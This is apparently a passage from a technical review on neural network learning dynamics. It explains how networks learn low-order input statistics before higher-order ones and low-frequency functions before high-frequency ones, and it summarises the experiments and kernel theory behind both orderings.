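Refinetti and colleagues derived the order for one neuron with $D$ inputs and two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each class has its own rectangle. The first two inputs are the coordinates of a point in the rectangle for its class, and the other inputs are noise. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose both rectangles are 4 wide and 2 tall, with centres at (1, 1) for class +1 and (−1, −1) for class −1. They meet only along the horizontal line $x_2 = 0$, which separates the classes perfectly.

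The neuron computes $\lambda = \langle w, x\rangle/\sqrt{D}$ and outputs $\sigma(\lambda)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function. It trains on a new example at every step, with squared error as the loss. The average change in weight $w_i$ is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \sigma(\lambda))\,\sigma'(\lambda)\,x_i\big]$$

Expanding $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ as power series in $\lambda$ shows how higher-order statistics enter the learning rule. Each $\lambda$ contains one factor of the weights and one of the inputs, so a term with $k$ weights averages a product of $k+1$ inputs. Refinetti and colleagues solved the equation with more and more of these terms included.

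The term contains no weights, so it is the average of the label times the input. This equals $m/2$, where $m$ is the difference between the class means. The weights grow in the direction of $m$, which is (1, 1) in the example, so the boundary is a diagonal line that misclassifies 6.25 per cent of points.

Terms with one weight add the covariance. The weights no longer grow forever but settle where $\Sigma w$ is proportional to $m$, with $\Sigma$ the covariance of all the inputs together. $\Sigma$ combines the spread within each class and the gap between the class means. The gap only contributes another multiple of $m$, so it doesn't affect the direction, and the solution is

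$$w_F \propto \Sigma_W^{-1} m$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier in statistics. It gives less weight to directions in which each class is widely spread. In the example, the variance within a class is 4/3 horizontally and 1/3 vertically, so the weights turn to (1/4, 1) and the error drops to 1.56 per cent.

Terms with two weights contain third-order moments, but they add nothing here. Each rectangle is symmetric about its centre, so the third-order cumulants within a class are zero.

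Terms with three weights bring in $K$, the fourth-order cumulants within the classes. The weights now settle where

$$c_1 m = c_2\,\Sigma_W w + c_3\,K[w,w,w]$$

Here $K[w,w,w]$ is the vector obtained by multiplying $K$ by the weights three times, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are treated as constants. If the data are nearly Gaussian, so that the last term is small, the first correction to Fisher's discriminant points along

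$$-\Sigma_W^{-1} K[w_F, w_F, w_F]$$

In the example this direction is (1/16, 1), which is close to the ideal (0, 1).

| Statistics used | Direction of $(w_1, w_2)$ | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | (1, 1) | 6.25% |
| Means and covariance | (1/4, 1) | 1.56% |
| Fourth-order correction, taken alone | (1/16, 1) | 0.39% |
| Best straight line | (0, 1) | 0 |

The last step of the derivation is the least complete, because the three "constants" depend on the weights. The calculation therefore gives the line along which the correction acts, but not the correction's size or sign. $\lambda$ is also not especially small in the simulations, where the weights start with variance 1. For these reasons, Refinetti and colleagues also trained the full neuron. Its weights first lined up with the difference in means, then turned towards Fisher's discriminant. The neuron eventually reached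 zero test error, which neither of those classifiers can do.

They also trained the neuron on two Gaussian imitations of the rectangles, one with the right means and the other with the right means and covariances. All three neurons did equally well on the real rectangles at first. The neuron trained on data with only the right means then got stuck at the first classifier in the table. The one trained with the right covariances matched the neuron trained on real rectangles for longer, then got stuck at the second. The same order appeared when the researchers varied the number of training examples instead of the number of steps.

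This neuron's decision boundary is a straight line throughout training. Nakkiran and colleagues measured simplicity by agreement with a linear classifier, and by that measure the neuron is exactly as simple at the end of training as at the beginning. Only the statistics that determine the slope of the line become more complex. So a network can use statistics of increasing order without learning functions of increasing complexity.

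Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, proved that if all classes have the same moments up to order $N$, no polynomial of degree $N$ in the inputs can beat the best constant guess, for the usual convex losses. With $N = 1$, a linear classifier can't beat that guess unless the class means differ. The first, linear phase of learning therefore depends on differences in means, but once those exist, fourth-order statistics can still help determine which linear classifier is best.

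### Training on copies of CIFAR-10

The derivation is hard to extend even to a two-layer network, but the experiment with imitation rectangles is easy to extend. Refinetti and colleagues did so by making copies of CIFAR-10 that preserve only some of its statistics.

For the simplest useful copy, they fitted a Gaussian to each of the ten classes and sampled images from it. The samples look nothing like photographs, but they have the right means and covariances for each class and no higher-order cumulants, apart from small effects of clipping values to the pixel range. No copy could also match the third-order cumulants and have none beyond them, because a distribution has either no nonzero cumulants beyond the second order or infinitely many.

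The team therefore used image generators to make the better copies. They trained ten Wasserstein GANs (WGANs), one for each class, and checked that the means and covariances of the generated images approached those of the real images. Ordinary GANs had produced attractive images with the wrong covariances. The best copy was an existing set of images from a diffusion model, labeled by a separate classifier.

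They then trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on each copy and on the real photographs, starting from the same initial weights each time. They tested each trained network on real photographs.

| Training images | Statistics of each class | Test accuracy matches training on real images for |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copy | Means and covariances | about 50 steps |
| WGAN copy | Also some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 steps |
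| Diffusion-model copy | Higher-order statistics, more accurately | about 2,000 steps |

With batches of 128 images, 50 steps is about an eighth of an epoch and 2,000 steps is about five epochs. For the first 50 steps, a network trained only on coloured noise with means and covariances matching those of the photographs classifies photographs as accurately as one trained on photographs.

The better copies can't be neatly ranked by the order of statistics they match. Their third-order cumulants are probably all somewhat wrong, so a network that used every third-order cumulant should have shown a difference soon after the Gaussian copy fell behind. Since the curves stayed together much longer, Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant matters to the network at that stage. The experiment is much stronger evidence that networks learn means and covariances first than that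 they learn higher-order statistics in any particular order.

Refinetti and colleagues compared accuracies and losses, not individual answers, so the matched networks may have misclassified different photographs. They call for finer measures.

They did rule out two other explanations. One is that the Gaussian copy fails after 50 steps because a class contains several distinct groups of images, which a single Gaussian blurs together. To test this, they merged the ten classes into two and compared a copy made from two Gaussians with one made from ten. Training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on either copy matched training it on real images for the same number of steps, although the ten-Gaussian copy gave better results in the long run.

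The other possible explanation is that the network starts with random weights. A sum of many inputs with random weights is roughly Gaussian whatever the inputs are, so a new network might be unable to detect anything beyond means and covariances. But a ResNet18 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, whose weights were no longer random, went through the same sequence faster when the team retrained it on CIFAR-10.

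The pattern also held for a two-layer fully connected network, a deeper convolutional network, and a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, the Gaussian copy matched real images early on for the two-layer network and LeNet, but a gap appeared very early in training for the deeper networks. This may be partly because the covariances are harder to estimate with only 500 training images per class. Refinetti and colleagues leave the question open. The gap is the clearest sign in their data that the Gaussian phase could be short or absent for deep networks on harder tasks.

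### Testing on edited and synthetic images

Training a network on Gaussian noise shows what it can learn from means and covariances alone, but doesn't directly show that a network trained on photographs relies on them. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones throughout training. They also extended the idea to text, where the frequencies of short word sequences replace moments.

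"Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity" sets two criteria for concluding that a network uses statistics only up to a certain order. Grafting the low-order statistics of class B onto images of class A should make the network classify them as B, and deleting the higher-order statistics should not make it perform worse.

For grafting, they used optimal transport, which changes one distribution into another while moving the samples as little as possible. To give images with mean $\mu_A$ and covariance $\Sigma_A$ the mean $\mu_B$ and covariance $\Sigma_B$, the best map is

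$$T(x) = M(x - \mu_A) + \mu_B, \qquad M = \Sigma_A^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\,\Sigma_B\,\Sigma_A^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_A^{-1/2}$$

With a single pixel, $M$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the pixel has mean 100 and standard deviation 20 in class A, and mean 150 and standard deviation 40 in class B, a value of 110 becomes $2 \times 10 + 150 = 170$. A milder edit, which mainly affects first-order statistics, adjusts each pixel separately to the range of values it has in class B. A picture of a Pekinese dog edited this way to match the goldfish class still clearly shows a dog, with slightly redder fur.

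To delete higher-order statistics, they used maximum-entropy sampling. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is, so the maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean and covariance has those statistics and otherwise as little structure as possible. If pixel values can be any number, this distribution is a Gaussian. Real pixel values have a fixed range, and values outside it might affect a network's output, so they also produced samples that stay within the range. For a first-order version, they drew each pixel independently.

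The team trained two modern image architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, as the main networks. Each ran for 65,536 steps with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. To check that the results didn't depend on this choice, the team also trained a third architecture by SGD with momentum.

On CIFAR-10, a network unaffected by the edits would assign well under 10 per cent of the images to the target class, because it would still classify most of them correctly by their original content. ConvNeXt assigned over 40 per cent of the images with grafted means and covariances to the target class after about 1,000 steps. Every architecture peaked well above 10 per cent. When only the means were grafted, the effect peaked after about 500 steps, which fits the idea that networks learn first-order statistics first.

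On the synthetic images, accuracy likewise peaked earlier, and at a lower level, for samples with only first-order structure than for samples that also had the right covariances. On some datasets, certain networks were briefly better at classifying images made of independent random pixels than at classifying real ones. Network size made little difference.

So the criteria are only partly met. Even at its peak, ConvNeXt didn't assign most of the grafted images to the target class, although a network this early in training also misclassifies many ordinary photographs.

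After the peak, sensitivity to low-order statistics faded, often until accuracy on the altered images was below chance. This decline need not mean that the network forgot what it learned first, so it does not necessarily conflict with the retention that Nakkiran and colleagues reported. They measured retention on ordinary test images, where low-order and high-order statistics usually agree. A grafted image has the means and covariances of one class and the shapes of another, so a network that uses both will classify it by shape once it has learned the shapes well. The synthetic images contain no such conflict, but by late in training they are very unlike what the network has learned to recognize.

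Among the other datasets, MNIST and Fashion MNIST (a similar collection of clothing images) showed little fading, probably because means and covariances alone are enough to produce recognisable digits and clothes. On photographs of house numbers, no network ever did better than chance on first-order samples. House numbers come in so many colours and fonts that the average image of a 3 is presumably much like the average image of a 7. If the class means are too similar to learn from, the first stage of the sequence is missing.

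### Training without the simple statistics

If networks depend on low-order statistics early on, removing those statistics from the training data should slow learning. Quirke and Belrose edited images so that all classes had the same mean, or the same mean and covariance. They then trained networks on growing amounts of the edited data and added up the validation losses to get a score, which is higher when the data are harder to learn. The table gives scores for CIFAR-10 with every pixel value standardised.

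| Network | Unedited | Equal means | Equal means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

Removing differences in means made learning harder for every network, though only slightly for ConvNeXt. Making a fully connected network wider than 500 to 1,000 units didn't help it recover. Removing differences in covariance slowed the simpler networks further but made the data far easier for ConvNeXt to learn.

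Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Equalising the covariances requires a different transformation for each class. Real pixel values fill a box, since each has a minimum and a maximum, and each transformation slants that box differently. A powerful network can learn to recognise the resulting shapes. ConvNeXt and Swin at first learned more slowly on these images than on any others, but after about 16 epochs their losses suddenly dropped below those of networks trained on unedited images.

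The final scores are therefore a poor test of the hypothesis. However, the networks took 16 epochs to learn to use the high-order clue to the label that the edit had added, even though the clue was very strong. Two edits that avoid adding such a clue gave inconsistent results. One of them, which removes only some of the differences in covariance, usually slowed learning less than equalising the means alone did.

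### Why low orders might come first

Belrose and colleagues motivate the ordering with a Taylor expansion of the loss around the average input $\mu$. For an input with one coordinate, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)] = \mathcal{L}(\mu) + \frac{\mathcal{L}''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \frac{\mathcal{L}'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \cdots$$

When the loss is expanded around the mean of the data, the first term depends only on the mean, the next adds the variance, and later terms add higher-order statistics in turn. If only the first few terms matter, the loss can depend only on the first few orders of statistics.

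This equation is exact if the loss is smooth and the series converges over the whole range of inputs. Most networks, however, contain units with a kink at zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that smooth functions can approximate such units as closely as one likes. But closer approximations have larger higher derivatives near the kink, and the rest of the argument works only if those derivatives are modest.

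The remaining steps are heuristic, as Belrose and colleagues' own wording suggests:

- If inputs lie between 0 and 1, moments get smaller as the order rises. There are also many more of them at each order. The two effects roughly cancel if the coordinates are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.
- If the higher derivatives are well behaved at the start of training, dividing by 2, 6, 24 and so on makes the later terms small. The argument assumes this good behaviour.
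- During training, the derivatives adapt to the statistics of the data, and the later terms grow. Belrose and colleagues find it natural to suppose that they grow in order, partly because the early terms account for more of the initial loss and so offer gradient descent more to gain.

The last step is the one that would explain the ordering, but it has the least support. We can't infer how fast training can reduce a term's contribution to the loss from its initial size alone.

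*Position* raises another possibility, that networks learn the most common patterns first. Low-order statistics would then come early because common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be easy to describe with them. The experiments on photographs can't distinguish this explanation from a preference for low-order statistics themselves, but experiments on artificial data can, because the researcher decides how often each pattern occurs.

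### Diffusion models and the cost of higher orders

Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, provide such a dataset and evidence that the ordering extends beyond classifiers. A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that has been added to real images. It can then generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. The training images have no labels, so the relevant statistics are those of the whole collection.

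The team trained a U-Net, a convolutional network often used for denoising, to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images. During training they also tested it on Gaussian copies of the images. For about the first 1,000 steps, its loss was the same on real images as on a copy with the same mean and covariance. A network using higher-order statistics would have done better on the real images, which contain them. After about 1,000 steps, the U-Net did do better on the real images. The same sequence appeared with 100,000 photographs of faces.

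To explain the delay, they analysed a single neuron that learns to remove noise from artificial data with $d$ coordinates. The data look like plain Gaussian noise except in two hidden directions:

$$x = \sqrt{\beta_u}\,\lambda u + \sqrt{\beta_v}\,\nu v + z$$

Along $u$, the data are Gaussian with a larger variance, so the covariance is enough to find it. Along $v$, the variance is the same as in the remaining directions, but the value $\nu$ is always +1 or −1, so only fourth-order statistics reveal it. Every example contains both patterns, so if the neuron finds one faster, it isn't because the other is rarer.

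Let $\alpha$ be the overlap between the neuron's weights and a hidden direction, where 1 is a perfect match. Random weights in $d$ dimensions start with an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$. If the lowest-order statistic that reveals the direction has order $k$, and the neuron's activation function can respond to it, each step changes the overlap by roughly

$$\eta\, c\, \alpha^{k-1}$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate and $c$ a constant. For the covariance, $k = 2$, so $\alpha$ grows in proportion to itself, like compound interest, and needs about $\log d/\eta$ steps. For the fourth-order direction, $k = 4$, and growth depends on the cube of a tiny number. The neuron then needs about $d/\eta$ steps to get going.

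The learning rate can't be large, because each step uses one random example and the errors have to average out. Over $n$ steps, $\eta$ must be well below $1/\sqrt{nd}$. Combining this with the number of steps gives

$$n \gg d\,\log^2 d \ \text{ for the covariance,} \qquad n \gg d^3 \ \text{ for the fourth order, up to logarithms}$$

Bardone and colleagues prove versions of both results. For this neuron, at least, the order of learning is a theorem and not a heuristic.

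However, the theory overestimates the delay for real images. A greyscale CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so $d^3$ is about a billion. The U-Net began to use higher-order statistics after about 1,000 batches of 100 images, or 100,000 examples. The scaling law leaves out constant factors, but these are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Bardone and colleagues note that even $d^2$ examples, which they expect a better algorithm could reach, would not fully explain how quickly the U-Net moves beyond the Gaussian copy.

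The training also differs. In the theory, the neuron trains with SGD and its weights are reset to length 1 after every step, while the U-Net trained with Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes. Without the reset, a single neuron's weights shrink to zero for many common activation functions, and the neuron learns nothing. Wide networks did not have this problem in simulations with either optimiser.

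Learning is probably faster because low-order and high-order patterns in real images are related. If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are positively correlated in the artificial data, the covariance also contains information about $v$, and a neuron that is learning $u$ moves towards $v$ as well. Bardone and colleagues prove that it can then find both directions with only about $d\log^2 d$ examples, provided that its initial overlaps with them have the same sign.

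An image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In textures, whose statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the amplitudes determine the covariances, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a two-layer network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, and tested it on patches with the phases swapped between the classes. At first the swap made no difference, so the network was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the original ones, which shows that it had begun to use the phases.

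In the theoretical model, a neuron that must tell two classes apart by phases alone needs roughly $N^3$ examples for inputs with $N$ coordinates if all the waves are equally strong on average. In natural images, strength falls off with frequency according to a power law. With such inputs, the number of examples can drop to little more than a constant multiple of $N$, even though the amplitudes are the same in both classes. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 also learned phase information faster with power-law inputs. Low-order statistics that are useless for the task itself can thus still speed up the learning of higher-order ones.

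## Low frequencies before high frequencies

Ricci and colleagues studied waves that are patterns in an image. Other researchers use waves to describe the function that a network computes, and they measure the function's complexity by its frequency. They find that networks usually fit the slowly varying, low-frequency part of a target early and the rapidly varying, high-frequency part late. This tendency is called spectral bias, though some of these researchers call it the frequency principle.

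### What the frequency of a function is

Suppose a network has a single input $z$ between 0 and 1, and has to learn

$$g(z) = \sin(2\pi\cdot 2z) + \sin(2\pi\cdot 20z)$$

As $z$ goes from 0 to 1, the slow wave completes 2 cycles and the fast one completes 20. Changing the input by 0.025 can take the fast wave from its peak to its trough, but moves the slow wave through only a twentieth of its cycle. A network with spectral bias first outputs something close to the slow wave and adds the fast one later. Almost any function is a sum of such waves, and the Fourier transform gives the amplitude and phase of each.

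*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes response frequency from image frequency. Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so a uniform grey picture has only frequency zero and a sharp edge adds high frequencies. Response frequency is how quickly the network's output changes when the brightness of a pixel changes. A classifier of 784-pixel digits is a function of 784 variables, and if it has strong high response frequencies, a tiny change to an image can change its answer. An image can have high frequencies while the network's response has low ones, because the output can change smoothly with pixel brightness even when the image contains a sharp edge. Below, "frequency" alone means response frequency.

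### The founding experiments

Two groups independently reported the effect in 2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. They ran 80,000 steps of Adam on the whole training set at once, instead of SGD, so that random batches couldn't affect the result. Every 100 steps they measured how much of each wave the network had reproduced, and they averaged over ten runs with different random phases. The network reproduced the low frequencies first.

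In Rahaman and colleagues' experiment, the network learned the slow waves first even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that the fastest initially contributed about 100 times as much to the squared error as the slowest. This is evidence against a common explanation, repeated in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025), that gradient descent learns low frequencies first because they usually have the largest amplitudes, and fitting them therefore reduces the loss most. Large amplitudes may strengthen the ordering in natural data, but they can't be its only cause.

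Rahaman and colleagues also nudged the weights of a trained network in random directions. As the nudges grew, the high-frequency parts of its output deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency parts, which suggests that representing high frequencies requires many weights to be precisely tuned to one another.

Computing a Fourier transform over the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image is impractical, so "On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks" tested MNIST indirectly. The experiment used two classes of digits and added a wave to the training targets as noise. Low-frequency noise hurt the network's performance on clean validation labels. With high-frequency noise, the validation loss dipped early in training and then rose, and making the noise stronger hardly affected the lowest validation loss. In a related test, the network fitted the true labels after about 200 steps, before it had learned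 the high-frequency noise.

In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, the other group, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), trained a network to fit $\sin x + 2\sin 3x + 3\sin 5x$, rounded to the nearest multiple of 2. Their network also learned the main frequencies from low to high, even though the faster waves were again stronger. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they measured frequency only along the direction in which the training images vary most. This is limited evidence, since a function can vary slowly in that direction and rapidly in others.

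The 2019 paper by Xu and colleagues therefore added a test that uses all directions at once. For each image $x_i$, they replaced the label with a weighted average of the labels of nearby images:

$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{C_i}\sum_j y_j\, e^{-|x_i - x_j|^2/2\delta}$$

Here $C_i$ makes the weights sum to 1 and $\delta$ sets how far the average reaches. This average is the low-frequency part of the labels, and the remainder is the high-frequency part. They split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the errors. For a wide range of $\delta$, the relative error of the low-frequency part fell much faster than that of the high-frequency part. This held for a fully connected network on MNIST and for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, including the 16-layer VGG16, with either SGD or gradient descent on the whole training set. A network therefore matches the typical label in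 a neighbourhood of images before the individual labels that differ from it. Images count as neighbours here if their pixel values are close, which is a crude measure of how alike two photographs are.

*Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) shows the decision boundary of a VGG-style network after 1, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 epochs of training on a classification problem whose true boundary is wavy. The learned boundary gains higher frequencies as training continues.

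*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found spectral bias in modern classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also found that training changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class. A good classifier can therefore vary slowly around its examples and still change quickly between classes.

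The Jacobi method, a classical way of solving equations on a grid step by step, removes high-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues solved Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics, with both this method and a neural network, and saw the network capture low frequencies first instead. They then combined the two, training a network until it had captured the low frequencies and using the Jacobi method for the rest.

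### Why the slow part comes first

The most precise explanation applies to networks in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little during training that the network's features barely change. Very wide networks can train this way. The output is then nearly a linear function of the weights, though not of the inputs.

Let $r_t$ be the list of errors on the training examples after $t$ steps, meaning the targets minus the outputs. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, a step of gradient descent changes the weights by

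$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \eta\sum_j r_{t,j}\,\nabla f(x_j)$$

where $\nabla f(x_j)$ lists how much each weight affects the output on example $x_j$. Because the output is nearly linear in the weights, the output on $x_i$ changes by

$$\eta\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,r_{t,j}, \qquad K(x_i,x_j) = \langle\nabla f(x_i),\nabla f(x_j)\rangle$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which also appears in Hu and colleagues' proof of the linear first phase. In the lazy regime it stays fixed, so the errors follow a simple rule:

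$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta K)\,r_t$$

The eigenvectors of $K$, which satisfy $Kv_i = \lambda_i v_i$, are patterns of error that keep their shape under this rule. With many training examples, each eigenvector traces out a function of the input, called an eigenfunction. At every step, the error along $v_i$ shrinks by the factor $(1 - \eta\lambda_i)$, independently of the other patterns.

With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the error in a pattern with eigenvalue 1 by 0.9, and the error in a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 by 0.999. After 50 steps, about 0.5 per cent of the first error remains ($0.9^{50}$), compared with about 95 per cent of the second ($0.999^{50}$). The second error needs about 5,300 steps to shrink to 0.5 per cent. An error's initial size doesn't affect the factor, which fits Rahaman and colleagues' finding that the order of learning stayed the same when the amplitudes changed.

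Smooth functions usually have the large eigenvalues because $K$ is typically large for similar inputs and falls off as they move apart. Correcting the output on one example therefore also shifts the outputs on its neighbours. If the error varies slowly, neighbouring examples have errors of the same sign, and each correction helps the others. If the error oscillates quickly, neighbouring examples need opposite corrections, which largely cancel.

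Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a network with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly around a circle. The eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. Up to a common constant, the eigenvalue at frequency $k$ is

$$\frac{k^2+1}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}\ \text{ for even } k \ge 2, \qquad \frac{1}{\pi^2k^2}\ \text{ for odd } k \ge 3$$

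Both fall roughly as $1/k^2$, so doubling the frequency should roughly quadruple the learning time. This prediction was tested by training networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5 per cent of its initial value.

| Network | Measured growth of training time with frequency $k$ |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer | $k^{1.94}$ |
| Five hidden layers | $k^{1.94}$ |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers | $k^{2.11}$ |

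The prediction held well even for deep networks that the theory didn't cover. In another example from the same paper, a network trained on the sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14 matched the slower wave after 50 epochs but took about 22,000 to match the whole function. The network learned the waves in the predicted order, but the ratio between the two times was about 440, while the eigenvalues predict about 15.

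When inputs with $d$ coordinates are spread evenly over a sphere, the training time needed to learn a function of frequency $k$ grows roughly as $k^d$. With ten coordinates, doubling the frequency would multiply the training time by about 1,000. The lowest-frequency functions on a sphere are the constant function and then the linear functions, so in this setting spectral bias also produces the constant and linear phases described earlier.

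Researchers dispute how far lazy training describes large practical networks, and Basri and colleagues leave the question open. Some explanations of why networks learn low frequencies first don't assume lazy training. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a function with strong high frequencies must be steep, and that the size of a network's weights limits how steep its function can be. Since weights grow gradually during training, the network can only fit strong high frequencies later. They measured the weights growing as the network fitted higher frequencies. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also derives the order from the smoothness of the network's function.

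### How inputs and training choices change the order

According to the kernel argument, networks first learn the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, which don't always have the lowest frequencies. The eigenvalues depend on the activation function, as the title of *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) indicates, and on the bias terms. Without bias terms, the one-hidden-layer network on the circle has eigenvalue zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards. This is because $\max(a, 0)$ equals $a/2 + |a|/2$. On the circle, $a$ is a wave of frequency 1, and $|a|$ repeats every half-turn, so it contains only even frequencies. No sum of such units can therefore contain frequency 3. Basri and colleagues fitted a network of this kind to 51 points from $\cos 3\theta$. It matched the points using even frequencies but was badly wrong between the points.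 It didn't have this problem with $\cos 4\theta$, even though that wave has a higher frequency.

Uneven data can also change the order. Where training examples are dense, more of them push the output in the same direction, so learning is faster. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, found that the time to learn frequency $k$ near a point $x$ grows as

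$$\frac{k^d}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of training inputs. They derived this for the circle, with a density that is constant within each region, and their experiments suggest that it extends to more coordinates. On the circle, $d$ is 2. If one region has 16 times the density of another, the formula predicts that a wave of frequency 3 in the dense region takes only 9/16 as long to learn as a wave of frequency 1 in the sparse one.

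In their demonstration, the network took 40 epochs to fit the low-frequency part of the target in a region with sparse training data, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part in a region with dense data. Stopping training early is therefore an imperfect way to avoid fitting high-frequency noise, because the network may learn the noise where data are dense before it learns the signal where data are sparse.

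Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022), in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, showed how to undo this effect by giving examples in sparse regions more weight in the loss, which restores the ordering for evenly spread inputs, apart from numerical errors. They can also reverse the order by using a loss that weights errors at frequency $k$ by roughly $k^{2s}$. Since the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-d}$, the speed of learning scales as about $k^{2s-d}$, so if $s$ is above $d/2$, the network learns high frequencies first. The usual order therefore depends partly on using a loss that weights errors at all frequencies equally.

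Input encoding matters because a function's frequency depends on the coordinates the network receives. Rahaman and colleagues placed points $z$ between 0 and 1 along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and gave the network each point's two coordinates. The target was a sum of waves in $z$ with frequencies from 20 to 200. On a plain circle, the network showed the usual strong bias toward low frequencies. High frequencies became easier to learn as the researchers added petals (up to 20 in related classification tests). A function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a curve that keeps doubling back.

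An encoding can even reverse the order. If the inputs are $z$, $\cos(400\pi z)$ and $\sin(400\pi z)$, a wave of frequency 200 in $z$ is a linear function of the inputs, while a wave of frequency 5 is not. A network that learns linear functions first should then learn the frequency-200 wave before the frequency-5 wave.

Large initial weights can completely hide the low-to-high order. Xu and colleagues trained two networks to fit a staircase version of the line $y = x$, one starting from weights with standard deviation 0.1 and the other from weights with standard deviation 10. Both fitted the 600 training points, but the network with large initial weights still fluctuated sharply between them. These fluctuations were present before training, and they remained because training corrects errors only at the training points.

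### How image spectra affect learning

Ricci and colleagues found in 2026 that networks use the amplitudes of an image's frequency components before their phases. Their theory explains why phases are hard to learn alone and why the spectrum of natural images helps.

In their model, one class of inputs is Gaussian noise with $N$ coordinates. The other class is the same kind of noise, but with the phase of one wave altered in a way that leaves the means and covariances unchanged. A single neuron has to tell them apart. Let $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ be the overlaps between its weights and the two directions that make up the altered wave. If all waves are equally strong on average, the average loss near the start of training is approximately

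$$1 - c_1(\alpha_u^4 + \alpha_v^4) + c_2\,\alpha_u^2\alpha_v^2$$

with $c_1$ and $c_2$ constants. Random weights have overlaps of about $1/\sqrt N$, so the useful part of the loss is only about $1/N^2$, and SGD has almost no slope to follow. This is why the neuron needs roughly $N^3$ examples, which Ricci and colleagues prove for SGD that uses each example once. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, $N^3$ is about 17 million.

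If the waves differ in strength, the useful part of the loss is multiplied by $\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the altered wave. When $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt N$, the useful part rises from $1/N^2$ to $1/N$, the size expected for a pattern visible in the covariance. This would explain why the number of examples needed drops to nearly a constant multiple of $N$, but that drop is a conjecture, unlike the $N^3$ result. Ricci and colleagues calculated the average drift of SGD but not its random fluctuations, and they simplified the spectrum to a few strong waves, with all the others equal in strength.

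In a simulation with $N = 300$ and six strong waves, one of them altered, SGD aligned with all six within about 100,000 steps. It later lost its alignment with the five uninformative waves, and the loss began to fall only after about a million steps, still far fewer than $N^3$ (27 million).

Experiments on textures agree with this account. Setting all amplitudes to 1 greatly delayed learning, and giving both classes the same natural amplitudes sped it up again. The spectrum of the images therefore influences which directions SGD finds early, and natural images are strongest at low image frequencies. In the model, a phase pattern should be easier to find in a strong, low-frequency wave than in a weak, high-frequency one. This advantage comes from the strength of the wave in the data, so it doesn't show that the network prefers slowly varying functions.

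### Why frequency and input statistics give different orders

Ricci and colleagues distinguish their result from spectral bias, since networks learn amplitudes before phases regardless of image frequency. Learning low-order input statistics before high-order ones is also distinct from learning low frequencies before high ones, although the two orderings sometimes coincide. They do, for example, when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. A target of frequency $k$ is then a polynomial of degree $k$ in the input coordinates, and detecting it requires averaging the product of the label and at least $k$ of those coordinates.

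Targets with the same frequency can depend on statistics of different orders. In Bardone and colleagues' artificial data, one hidden direction shows up in the covariance and the other only in fourth-order statistics. A neuron aligned with either direction computes the same function up to a rotation, so its frequency is the same in both cases. Spectral bias therefore can't explain why the neuron aligns with the first direction far sooner.

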